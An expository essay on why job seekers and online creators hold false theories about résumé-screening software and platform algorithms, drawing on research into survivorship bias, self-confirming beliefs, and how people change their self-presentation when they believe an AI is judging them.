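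But the bias disappeared when newcomers could see why earlier investors had backed a project. If everyone sees the same die, a newcomer with a 9 can compare her project with others that had a 9, and the record is accurate. Advice from people in a similar position is more reliable for the same reason.

### Who passes the stories on?

Seven in ten people aged 16 to 24 find educational and career opportunities on social media, according to a study that Fortune (2025) reported. Fortune (2023) quotes a report on TikTok career advice that found most creators were "sharing their personal career experience and calling it career coaching".

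Some creators also have something to sell. Jonathan Javier and Jerry Lee started Wonsulting after finding their own way through the job market. They give away short tips on TikTok, and their company sells résumé and job search packages for $147 to $1,497 (Fortune, 2021). In one viral video, Lee advised people to paste the job description into their résumé in tiny white letters so applicant tracking systems would find the résumé more easily. A recruiter who had worked with Microsoft and Twitter laughed at the advice as a relic of the 1990s, according to Entrepreneur's *TikTok Is Doling Out Age-Old Resume Advice*.

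Experts disagree about that trick. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup said it works, but might explain only 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one. Fortune (2024), which reported his estimate, also cites human resources staff who warn that the trick could get an applicant blacklisted. Success stories can't settle the disagreement, because an applicant blacklisted for hidden text will probably never find out.

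A coach whose advice is worthless can still collect impressive testimonials without lying. Suppose he has 1,000 clients, 300 of whom would have found a job within three months without him. He still ends up with 300 satisfied clients, and he needs only a dozen of them for his website. He may sincerely believe in his methods, since the clients who find work write to thank him and the others stop contacting him.

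Sellers also have a reason to prefer some theories to others. Future of Good's *What everyone gets wrong about the modern job search* argues that influencers, résumé writers and companies profit by convincing job seekers that they need special help to "beat" the software. Preptel, the company linked to the 75% claim, sold résumé services too. Applicants may pay for a résumé scanner if they believe that a program rejected them over keywords, but sellers have much less to offer those who believe that the recruiter stopped reading before she reached their application.

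YouTube has a similar trade in advice. In *Algorithmic experts*, Bishop (2020) studied two Americans who teach creators how the platform's algorithm works. Matthew Patrick, known as MatPat, had about 11 million subscribers, and Matt Gielen became known for an article on "reverse engineering" the algorithm. Both ran consulting businesses. Bishop calls their advice "algorithmic lore", a mixture of data, assumptions and storytelling.

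Much of the data came from a narrow range of channels. Gielen's article relied on data from a niche animation channel, which may be a poor guide for someone who makes parenting videos. Another of his charts showed the best video length as 10 to 13 minutes, but didn't show who made each video or what it was about. If established channels happen to favor that length, a beginner who stretches a six-minute video to eleven minutes may gain nothing.

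Patrick did think of a better test. He wanted to ask his viewers to unsubscribe and subscribe again, to find out whether YouTube gives more weight to recent subscribers, but he admitted that he had never dared to try it. Experts who earn their living on YouTube can't easily risk losing their audience to an experiment, so they mostly study whatever data they already have.

Bishop also found that the experts present themselves as revealing YouTube's secrets while often repeating its official advice. Gielen told creators to stick to a single topic, and YouTube told them on its training pages that consistency is key. In *How It Actually Works*, MacDonald (2023) argues that such videos are largely speculative and economically useful to the platform. The advice may still be right, since YouTube presumably knows what it promotes, but creators who pay a consultant for it may be buying advice they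 could have read for free.

### When shared lore holds real evidence

People who depend on an algorithm can also learn a lot from each other. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (2019), Bishop interviewed ten British beauty and lifestyle vloggers, who compared notes in private groups. One, Astrid, described asking others "are you having a terrible week too?" when her views fell. If only her views had fallen, the cause was probably her own videos, while a bad week for everyone pointed to YouTube. This is much better evidence than success stories, because the vloggers reported their failures and compared the same few days. It isn't proof, since a sunny weekend could also reduce everyone's views.

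Vloggers also gathered evidence from their viewers. Subscribers could once count on finding every new video in an inbox on the site, but by 2018 many creators suspected an algorithm had begun to filter the inbox. The fitness vlogger Carly Rowena polled her Instagram followers on whether one of her videos had appeared, with "I didn't see it!" as one of the two answers. The American vlogger Rachel Levin asked for screenshots and received 41 images, some of them irrelevant. Both requests gave people a reason to report that something had not happened, which people seldom do unprompted.

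Some of the most useful of these groups admit only established creators, and an association that circulated members' observations of platform changes charged $75 to $500 a year. The vloggers who described good experiences with the algorithm tended to be white and middle-class. A newcomer who joins may therefore learn what works for people who were already doing well.

How much a group can learn also depends on whether it knows who is missing. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) models people who learn from others' choices when some choices are more visible than others. It proves that, under certain conditions, perfectly rational learners can still reach the truth if they know how the selection works. One method is to give more weight to choices that are less likely to be seen. A reader of the 28 success stories could divide each count by the chance of such a story appearing.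 Dividing 20 by 0.5 and 8 by 0.05 recovers the 40 winners who used the trick and the 160 who did not.

But she has to know the posting rates. If she thought 10% of the other winners post, when only 5% do, she would estimate that there were only 80 of them and conclude that a third of all winners had used the trick. Zhao shows that even arbitrarily small mistakes about the selection can stop people from ever learning the truth.

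People can also learn from silence if they know who would have reported a success. In a class of 30 students who always announce their interviews, if a student used the trick and hasn't announced one, it hasn't worked for her yet. People learn almost nothing from the silence of strangers online, because they don't know how many of them tried the trick.

A group can also learn less if it copies its apparent winners too quickly. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who collected data, built theories and borrowed from each other. The simulated scientists could judge a theory only against the data they had gathered, while the researchers could check it against the whole simulated world. When the scientists favored theories that looked successful, they discarded bad ones efficiently, but they explored fewer alternatives and overestimated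 their own theories more. The gap was larger for more complex problems.

The vloggers faced a similar risk. One told Bishop she had started with beauty videos because she had heard they did well on YouTube. The lore may well have been right, since Astrid's occasional beauty videos often reached five times as many people as her usual ones about books. But if every newcomer follows it, nobody finds out what else might have worked.

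Job seekers could test a trick together by logging every application on the day they send it and tossing a coin to decide whether to use the trick. If the trick doubled the pass rate from 2% to 4%, they would need about 1,140 applications with it and the same number without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sixty students could reach that total by sending 40 applications each. A student working alone would expect 0.8 passes from 40 applications without the trick and 1.6 with it, a difference that could easily be lost in chance variation.

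## Why does a person's own experience fail to correct a false theory?

A job seeker can hold a false theory about screening software for years, even though she knows about all of her own failures and survivorship bias shouldn't distort what she learns from her applications. Employers rarely tell her why they turned her down, and she has too few successes to compare. She never sees what would have happened if she had done something else, and the software may change before she has worked out how it judges her.

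Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. Their example of a wicked environment is that of a New York physician in the early 20th century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and his predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands. An online creator can make a milder version of this mistake if she thinks a platform has shadowbanned her and starts posting less. Her total views will then fall, which she may take as proof of the shadowban.

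### A rejection without a reason

Suppose an applicant with a two-column résumé believes that software rejects every résumé with that layout. In fact the layout makes no difference, and each of her applications has a 2% chance of leading to an interview. Forty rejections in a row would still be evidence for her theory, because they are certain if it is true and have a probability of only $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%, under the correct theory. If she began by thinking the two theories equally likely, she should now be 69% sure of the false one.

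A job applicant can reason well and still keep a false theory about why screening software rejects her résumé. Rejections fit almost any such theory, so they can't show her whether the cause was a bad layout, a missing keyword or a recruiter who stopped reading. One interview would refute the layout theory, but it wouldn't tell her which of the others was right.

*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) reviews several reasons why people learn badly from experience. They may not know that there is anything to learn, or what it is, and they can't easily judge whether they have learned it. Adults also often decide that two things are connected because they are alike. One example in the review is a folk treatment for ringworm that uses bird droppings because the two look similar. Job seekers may reason similarly when they assume that a computer's rejection must have a mechanical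 cause, such as the font.

Outcomes also depend on luck and on other people. Decision theorists therefore advise people to judge a decision by how they made it. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that this feels wrong to most of us, because results are easier to see than the quality of a decision. An applicant who gets an interview from a careless application will probably send more careless applications.

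### When successes are rare

Comparing two versions of a résumé is a better method, but a test that sixty students could share is far too long for one applicant. To tell a 2% success rate from a 4% one, she needs this many applications with each version:

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=7.84\times\frac{0.0196+0.0384}{0.0004}\approx1{,}140$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten applications a week, the 2,280 applications would take more than four years.

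The low success rate causes most of the difficulty. If the two versions succeeded 20% and 40% of the time, which is also a doubling, she would need only about 80 applications of each.

Smaller comparisons often give the wrong answer. If she sends 50 of each version, there is an 18% chance that the better version will get fewer interviews than the worse one, and a 21% chance of a tie. If both versions have a 2% success rate, the new one still has a 35% chance of getting more interviews.

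Few job applicants test two versions of a résumé at the same time. It is more natural to send one version until the rejections become discouraging, change something, and stop making changes once an interview arrives. If 2% of applications lead to interviews, a batch of 20 has about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one. Someone who revises her résumé after every 20 applications will therefore probably find a version that seems to work within a few batches, even if none of her changes made any difference.

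### What a person never tries

Employers have trouble learning from experience too. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who hires only people who score above 10 on a test. He sees how well they do the job but never learns how the applicants he rejected would have done. Einhorn and Hogarth had pointed out such missing outcomes in a 1978 article on why people stay confident in their poor judgment.

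Suppose a manager hires people using a useless test, and 70% of all candidates would do the job well. He hires 100 high scorers, 70 succeed, and he concludes that the test works. He can't see that 70 of every 100 low scorers would have succeeded too. If he gives his new employees excellent mentors and 85 of them succeed, the test will look even better.

Job applicants get the same kind of selective feedback, because they learn only about the applications they send. Someone who believes that employers ignore anyone missing a listed skill will apply only for perfect matches, and will never find out how often the other employers would have replied. Bad luck can also create such a belief. Hogarth and colleagues discuss the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid anything that turned out badly before and so never correct a false first impression. If even good methods succeed only 4% of the time,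 someone who gives up on a method after one failure will abandon about 96% of the good ones on the first try.

A false theory can persist in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, an idea that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed in 1993. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) explains that each person in such an equilibrium does what is best given her beliefs, and nothing she observes contradicts them. Her beliefs have to be right only about what actually happens, whereas in the better-known Nash equilibrium they are also right about what would happen if she acted differently.

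A cardholder may think that leaving part of her bill unpaid helps her credit score. She makes every payment on time, leaves $500 unpaid, and watches her score rise as she expected. Her on-time payments could have raised it just as much without the debt, but she would have to pay in full for a while to find out. Her neighbor may believe the opposite, pay in full, and see his score rise too. People in the same position can hold different beliefs as long as each person's own experience fits what they believe.

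### The river and the lightning

Rational people who care about the future should sometimes try something new to see what happens. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) asked which false beliefs could survive such experiments. Their example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, the ancient Babylonian laws. Under its second law, an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused man took the accuser's house.

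The law relied on a superstition that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. A superstition that lightning strikes criminals would have been simpler for the rulers, because it needs no accusers or trials, but Fudenberg and Levine argue that it would not have lasted. Young people with long lives ahead of them would commit a few crimes to see what happened, find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and keep committing crimes.

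The belief about the river is harder to test. In the model, a suspect first decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, an accuser decides whether to accuse him or an innocent person. Say that the river drowns half of the people who enter it, guilty or not, that punishment costs 100, and that a false accusation is worth 10 to the accuser. His average results are:

| Whom he accuses | What he expects if he thinks the river spares the innocent | What he would really get |
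|---|---|---|
| The guilty person | −50 | −50 |
| An innocent person | −90 | −40 |

In the model, an accuser can't stay silent, so he accuses the guilty person, although lying would serve him better. Suspects learn that accusers tell the truth and that committing a crime leaves them worse off, so they commit few crimes, and accusers rarely have anyone to accuse. Even a patient and rational accuser doesn't try a false accusation, because he would risk death to learn something he might not be able to use for years.

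The difference is how far each false belief is from everyday life. In a society without crime, one unusual act is enough to test the belief about lightning. Testing the belief about the river takes two, because someone has to commit a crime before anyone else can make a false accusation about it. *Superstition and Rational Learning* proves, for a class of games in which each player moves at most once, that false beliefs two or more steps away from normal behavior can last even when people live very long lives and value the future almost as much as the present. A false belief about the immediate result of a person's own action can't keep such people from a better choice.

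### Does this argument apply to applicants?

Most folk theories about hiring software are like the lightning example, in that a person can test them without waiting for anyone else to act. An applicant who thinks that two-page résumés fail can send one tomorrow. If she behaved like the people in the model, her theory would not last.

A job applicant differs from the model's players in several ways. The proofs assume players who live long enough for almost any number of trials, while a job search may last a few months. The players also care a great deal about the future, but an applicant who needs to pay rent will send whichever résumé she thinks is best today. According to *Superstition and Rational Learning*, impatient people can keep a wide range of false beliefs. The model's players also know every possible move and see how each game ends, while an applicant may not even know whether software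 scored her. False theories that would be short-lived in the model can therefore survive among job seekers.

Applicants have other advantages in testing a theory. Changing a layout carries little risk, whereas committing a crime to test a belief is dangerous. Applicants can also share their results with each other, while the people in the model learn only from their own games.

A belief like the one about the river can be tested only after someone else acts. Suppose a company lets applicants ask for a human review, but its recruiters always refuse because they wrongly believe that people the software rejects make bad employees. Applicants expect a refusal, so hardly anyone asks. They are right about the recruiters, and any of them could check by asking once. But a recruiter can test his belief about applicants only after someone asks for a review, and he gets so few requests that he has little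 reason to experiment. False beliefs inside the company could therefore last longer than false beliefs among applicants.

### More data and a wrong explanation

In a self-confirming equilibrium, a person might correct her belief if she had the missing evidence. But if she has never considered the true explanation, plenty of evidence won't lead her to it. Esponda and Pouzo call this learning with a misspecified model, and illustrate it with a coin that lands heads half the time. Someone who thinks the only possible rates are 25%, 30%, 60% and 90% will become more and more certain of 60%. Someone who considers only 25% and 75% will keep swinging between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other, because both fit equally badly.

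The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which each flip favors the true rate $\theta^*$ over a supposed rate $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta^*\|\theta)=\theta^*\ln\frac{\theta^*}{\theta}+(1-\theta^*)\ln\frac{1-\theta^*}{1-\theta}$$

If the true rate is 50%, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true rate and the supposed rate is 0.020 for a supposed rate of 60% and 0.087 for 30%. The evidence counts against both, but more slowly against 60%, so the person comes to favor 60% over 30%.

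Job seekers can make the same mistake. An applicant might send some résumés unchanged on the day an advert appears and spend three days rewriting others. If recruiters read applications in order of arrival, 6% of the quick applications might lead to interviews, but only 2% of the rewritten ones. If she thinks only about the résumé's content and overlooks timing, she could conclude that the software penalizes polished writing, and another thousand applications sent the same way would make her more certain.

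Giving the applicant a more sophisticated theory may not help. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) models generations of people who learn from the previous generation's results, with more people adopting theories that lead to better choices. A new theory has no effect unless it explains the existing evidence better than the old one. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the old theory already explains all the evidence, so no new theory can replace it. Even a theory that fits the evidence better can lead to worse choices if people overreact to it. For example, if the applicant realizes that timing matters, she might start sending half-finished applications within minutes.

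### When the rule changes

Evaluators also change, which makes old evidence less useful. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a company that has just made a very large loss. If the loss was a bad result in a stable business, profits will probably recover. If it was the first sign of decline, the next result could be even worse. A creator whose views drop from 2,000 to 200 must make a similar judgment. If the platform hasn't changed, she should carry on as before. If it has changed its rule, her older posts are evidence about a rule that no longer applies, and she has only one post from which to judge the new rule.

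In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) studied how people cope with such changes. Twenty-five LGBTQ+ social media users in the United States completed weekly tasks for seven weeks in the summer of 2019 and then gave an interview. DeVito chose this group because a post that reaches the wrong people, such as an intolerant family, can harm them.

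All but three participants described at least one change to an algorithm, though many didn't call it that. They often mixed up kinds of change, and when DeVito asked specifically about algorithms, slightly under half of the changes they listed were to visible features. One participant who was getting fewer comments wrote, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Either explanation would fit the drop in comments.

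How people revised their theories depended on how detailed the theories already were. Some participants knew only that an algorithm existed or had some effect, such as choosing which posts people see. After a change, they tended to watch and wait or make small adjustments. One might stop posting for a while "until I understand better", and so get no new evidence about their own posts. Others had ideas about which factors the algorithm weighed. They read more, asked more people and experimented more, and they said they usually managed to adapt.

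Many participants were tired of adapting. One would spend at most an hour getting used to any change, and another expected whatever they learned to be out of date soon. Participants were usually willing to make the effort if a change fitted what they thought the platform was for. If it didn't, most used the platform less or left, but a few resisted. One, who believed Facebook had begun to favor the friends a user interacts with most, searched for neglected friends and liked many of their old posts.

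DeVito deliberately counted any change that participants perceived, whether or not it had happened. The study is therefore good evidence of how people revise their theories, but it can't show whether the new theories were more accurate.

### Controls that do nothing

Some platforms let users adjust the evaluator, which ought to give them quick feedback. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was working at random. Self-blame protects a false belief about the control, because users who think they set it badly have no reason to doubt that it works.

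The effect on satisfaction now looks much smaller than it did in 2018, when a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) had 762 people, from a sample designed to represent US adults, browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that selected them at random. The researchers estimated that providing a control raised satisfaction by only 0.13.

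The fake slider had little effect partly because only 28% of the people who had it used it. Those who did felt slightly more satisfied and in control, while an unused slider made little difference. A minute is a short time, and most participants saw posts on topics they had picked rather than their own feeds, but follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users found a similarly small effect. So fake controls probably don't please people much. The newer study did not test whether people blame themselves when a control fails, which matters more for how false theories survive.

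Résumé scanners can also mislead people by giving them feedback that doesn't apply to employers. An applicant adds keywords, and her score goes from 60 to 85 within seconds. This feedback is fast and plentiful, and it may accurately show how the scanner scores résumés. But the employer uses different software, or none, so she may be learning to meet criteria that no employer will apply.

### What can correct a false theory

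The easiest experiments don't require an interview. Many application forms fill in their own fields from an uploaded résumé, so an applicant who suspects that the software can't read her layout can upload her résumé and check whether her job titles end up in the right fields. This takes a few minutes and tests the theory directly, though another employer's software might read the file differently.

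Absolute beliefs are also much easier to test than modest ones. Someone who thinks two-page résumés never succeed needs only one success to know she is wrong. If they succeed 2% of the time, about 150 applications would give her a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That is still a lot of applications, but far fewer than the 2,280 she would need to find out whether one version is twice as good as another. She could send every third application in the form she distrusts and lose little even if she turned out to be right.

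Users can run larger tests when they work together. One of DeVito's participants recruited nine friends to find out whether Facebook treats a "love" reaction differently from a "like". They chose five friends, five pages and five groups that they had in common. Three people reacted to posts from these sources only with likes, three only with loves, three reacted as they normally would, and one didn't react at all. They charted how often the sources appeared in their feeds and concluded that loving a source's posts made it appear more often.

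The friends' test was much better than one person's impression because it compared different reactions to the same sources over the same period. But with only three people in each group, one heavy Facebook user could have produced the result. Assigning people to groups at random and repeating the test with new groups would have made the result more convincing.

People who pool their results are more likely to correct a false theory if they behave differently from one another. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's model, closed groups of similar people are more likely to keep false beliefs, because they make similar choices and so produce similar evidence. If sixty students all send one-page résumés, they can learn the success rate of one-page résumés precisely, but they can't learn whether two-page résumés would do better.

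People can also learn how misleading small samples are before they rely on them. Hogarth and colleagues report that after watching simulated outcomes one at a time, people gave quite accurate answers to probability problems they usually get wrong. A careers office could similarly let students run simulated job searches with two résumés, one with a 2% success rate and one with a 4% rate, and see how often the worse one does better.

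Employers could correct many false theories just by telling applicants how far their applications got. US lenders have to disclose more than that, because they must give reasons for turning down an applicant. For most purposes, it would be enough for employers to say whether the applicant failed a yes-or-no question, nobody opened the application, or a recruiter read it and rejected it. The applicant with the two-column résumé had a 45% chance of sending 40 applications without seeing any evidence against her theory. If recruiters opened a quarter of her applications and told her so, she would have a 94% chance of learning within ten applications that her layout had got past the software.

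## How do people change what they present when they believe an AI is judging?

Applicants who know nothing about a particular AI system may still have a theory about AI in general. A common one is that AI rewards logic and facts and gives little credit for feeling or intuition. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, that tested whether people act on this belief. The researchers found that people present themselves as more analytical when they learn that an AI, not a human, will assess them, which they called the AI assessment effect.

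An applicant who says she smiled for the software might have smiled just as much for a recruiter. Researchers can test whether believing an AI is judging makes a difference by randomly choosing which participants are told that one will judge them.

### Do real applicants adjust?

Goergen and colleagues first surveyed 1,421 applicants who had played assessment games from Equalture, a hiring software company. Equalture hadn't told them whether a person or an algorithm made the assessment. Most suspected an algorithm, with an average answer of 4.69 on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm). Applicants who suspected more involvement by an algorithm reported adjusting their behavior more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in how much people said they adjusted.

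The researchers then advertised a real event-planning job on Upwork, a site for freelancers. They stated in one version of the advert that an AI would assess applications, and in the other that a human would. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 for the AI version and 4.02 for the human one. The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

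The Upwork test was realistic, but the researchers couldn't fully randomize it. They sent invitations in alternating batches and excluded 16 freelancers who found and applied to both adverts. Freelancers also chose whether to apply, so the AI version may have attracted more analytical people rather than changing how anyone described themselves. The question asked freelancers to describe themselves "to convince" the AI or the recruiter, which encourages tailoring more openly than most application forms do.

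### What people think AI wants

To rule out differences in who applies, Study 1 randomly assigned 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. The researchers gave no details of the task so that nothing about it would suggest logic or intuition. On seven-point scales, people in the AI group said they would be more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those in the human group.

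The two groups differed much more in what they thought the assessor would value. When asked whether it would prioritize analytical qualities over intuitive ones, people gave average ratings of 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Each additional point on this rating was associated with a score about 0.18 points higher on the analytical scale, so the belief could account for roughly 0.3 of the 0.41-point difference between the groups. This estimate relies on a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the assessor but not the belief. People who had just described themselves as logical might then have concluded that the assessor would value logic.

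Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In Study 2, 1,166 people from a representative US sample showed the same effect, at 0.30 standard deviations. The researchers checked whether it depended on more than a dozen characteristics, including a test of AI knowledge, attitudes to AI, personality and experience of applying for jobs. Only age made a significant difference, with a weaker effect among older people, and that could be chance. General knowledge of AI may not help much because someone can understand how a language model works without knowing what a particular employer has set it to look for.

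### How far people move from their usual description

People also polish their self-descriptions for human assessors, so comparing AI with human assessors can't show how far either group has moved from what it would normally say. Study 3 added a baseline group who described how they approach tasks without any mention of assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Expecting an AI therefore raised the average by 0.43 points from the baseline, more than twice the 0.18-point increase from expecting a human. Goergen and colleagues call the baseline "the ground truth" in quotation marks, which is appropriate because an unassessed self-description can still be inaccurate.

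At least four days later, 1,138 of the participants answered again, many of them with a different assessor. Those who switched between a human and an AI averaged 6.00 when the AI assessed them and 5.52 when the human did. The researchers calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would pass with an AI assessor but fail with a human one.

The 27% is larger than the change in the overall pass rate because people's answers vary from day to day, so some would pass only with the human assessor. If scores followed a bell curve with the study's averages and spread, about 50% would pass under AI assessment and 31% under human assessment, a difference of 19 percentage points.

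Many employers take the best of whoever applies instead of using a fixed cut-off. If all applicants raised their scores by the same amount, their order wouldn't change and the employer would choose the same people. The AI assessment effect changes who gets the job only because some people adjust more than others. An applicant could lose her place to someone who is no more analytical than she is but has a stronger belief about what AI rewards.

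Participants in Study 3 also presented themselves to the AI as less creative, less willing to take risks, less concerned with ethical and social considerations, and less inclined to put in effort. The researchers treated these results as exploratory. If they hold up, they might matter more to employers hiring designers or social workers than to those hiring accountants.

### Choosing what to put first

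People can claim to be both analytical and intuitive on a rating scale, so four of the studies made them rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. A good performance could earn participants a place in a pool for future paid research. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first and 26 if they all come last, and a total of 18 is an even balance.

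| Study | Participants | Median total, human assessor | Median total, AI assessor | Median total, third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,789 | 18 | 16 | None |
| 5a | 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20 (questioned their expectations of the AI) |
| 5b | 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21 (explained why AI might focus on intuition) |
| 6 | 2,330 | 20 | 18 | 19 (AI first, human makes the final decision) |

The effects are small. Moving an analytical attribute up past one intuitive attribute lowers the total by one, so the typical difference in Study 4 amounts to two such swaps, with an effect size of $r = 0.11$. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the AI assessor would have the more analytical ranking about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the assessor made no difference. In Study 5b, the ordinary difference between AI and human assessors was even smaller ($r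 = 0.06$).

Studies 5a and 5b gave the best evidence that the belief about AI causes the change. In 5a, the effect disappeared in a group who had to think about what they expected the algorithm to be good at, then write down why they might be wrong. In 5b, people read that it was a "misjudgment" to think that algorithms can't process emotions, and had to give a reason why an algorithm might focus on emotions. They ranked the analytical attributes slightly lower than people with a human assessor did.

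Participants may have taken these instructions as a hint about how to win a place in the pool, most likely in Study 5b, where the researchers almost told them which attributes the algorithm might want. In a separate test, the milder instructions, which questioned the belief, closed only a little over half of the gap between what people expected of the AI and of the human, yet in the main study the difference in behavior disappeared entirely. Even if participants were responding to a hint, they were still adjusting to what they thought the assessor wanted, which is the main claim.

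Uneven drop-out is another weakness. In 5a, about 22% of the people who had to question their expectations quit, mostly at the writing task, compared with about 3% in each of the other groups. In 5b, the figures were about 16% and 4%. If analytical people were more likely to quit, the remaining group would look more intuitive even if nobody had changed their mind. But this probably doesn't explain the entire result in 5a, because by a rough calculation, those who quit would have to be more analytical than those who stayed by over a standard deviation.

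In Study 6, one group was told that AI would handle the early stages and a person would make the final decision, which is how some employers describe their hiring. Participants in this group fell between the other two groups. Employers who mention a human decision-maker could therefore expect applicants to adjust less to the AI, but still to adjust somewhat.

No other team appears to have directly repeated these experiments yet. The effect has appeared across several tasks and samples, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but the same three researchers ran all the experiments and recruited most participants from one online platform, Prolific.

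### Writing captions for ChatGPT

People may also change the work they produce. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 US workers on Prolific to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. The workers knew that the evaluator would score captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. About half learned that the evaluator was ChatGPT and the rest that it was a human, and neither group knew about the other. ChatGPT and three graduate students later graded all the captions out of 9.

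| Average per caption | Human evaluator | ChatGPT evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Writing time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Workers earned an extra $1 each time one of their captions ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Almog and colleagues chose this rule so that workers' effort would not depend on whether they thought ChatGPT graded more generously or more harshly than a human. If the researchers had instead paid for every caption that scored at least 7, a worker who expected ChatGPT to add two points to everyone's grade could have put in less effort and still earned the bonus. Under the ranking rule, those two points would raise her competitors' scores equally and leave her chance of a bonus unchanged.

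Paying by rank doesn't rule out every explanation based on workers' beliefs about the evaluator. Workers might think ChatGPT gives long captions higher scores, and write longer ones. Or they might think it can't tell careful captions from careless ones, so care would do little to improve their rank. Almog and colleagues favor another explanation, that people enjoy a human's approval more. Workers with a human evaluator reported being happier about a high score than workers with ChatGPT did (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). That difference fits the researchers' explanation, but it doesn't show that the prospect of approval made anyone write better captions.

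The two sets of grades seem to favor different groups, but Almog and colleagues reconcile them by accounting for length. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to the students' grades and 0.5 to ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT group's captions were 22 characters longer, so length alone should have raised their grades by about 0.22 points from the students and 0.11 from ChatGPT. Instead, the students graded them only 0.10 higher, and ChatGPT graded them 0.27 lower. At equal length, both graders gave higher grades to the captions written for a human, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation depending on the measure.

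Comparing captions of equal length has a drawback, because the expected evaluator affected how much people wrote. A 250-character caption was about average for people writing for ChatGPT but longer than usual for those writing for a human. People who wrote that much for a human may have been unusually diligent, which would make their captions better for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. An employer who just wanted the captions that graduate students liked best, whatever their length, would have done slightly better by telling workers that ChatGPT would judge their captions.

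Workers with a ChatGPT evaluator spent less time writing because they pasted twice as often, not because they rushed their own sentences. Pasted captions took about a third as long as typed ones, and the time difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for pasting.

Pasting is an imperfect sign of outside help, since someone can type out what ChatGPT suggests or paste a draft of their own. Only 13 of the 208 workers admitted to using a tool like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered workers $1 for correctly predicting whether AI-detection software would flag any of their captions. Twenty-nine predicted it would, including 13 who had never pasted anything.

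People may have pasted less when a human was judging because they expected the human to disapprove. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment by Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott in which evaluators marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT. In the captioning experiment, that expectation would have been mistaken, because the graduate students gave pasted captions higher grades than typed ones.

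### Do people lie more to an AI interviewer?

People may fabricate more about themselves when they believe an AI is judging them. *From Opacity to Transparency* describes experiments in which people recorded video interviews for an AI or a human evaluator. In the main experiment, 466 people applied for an imaginary management job, then reported how much they had told fictional stories, made up accomplishments or borrowed other people's experiences. Those with an AI evaluator scored 0.45 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with a human. They also promoted their real skills less and felt more stressed.

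Most interviewees in both groups said they made little up. The average was about 2 out of 7 in the AI group and about 1.6 in the human group. Some people may have been reluctant to admit to lying, though the researchers told them their answers wouldn't affect their pay.

In a more realistic version, 398 people wrote a short article for $3 and could then apply, by video interview, for a two-hour job that paid $50. The researchers promised to hire 100 of them, and did invite 100. Interviewees with an AI evaluator again reported more invention, by 0.42 points. Outside evaluators who compared each person's article with the interview also noticed more embellishment in the AI group, with an average of 3.55 against 2.92, and rated its interviews as worse overall. This makes it less likely that the groups differed only in how willing they were to admit to inventing things.

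Akshat Lakhiwal, one of the researchers, said that applicants "seemed to be throwing the kitchen sink at the situation" (University of Georgia, *Interviewing with AI?*). Participants said they had to embellish to do well in an unpredictable environment. On this account, people exaggerate because they have no clear theory of what the AI rewards, whereas Goergen's participants became more analytical because they had one. A third group of interviewees, who read an explanation of the AI's criteria, reported inventing about as little as those with a human evaluator.

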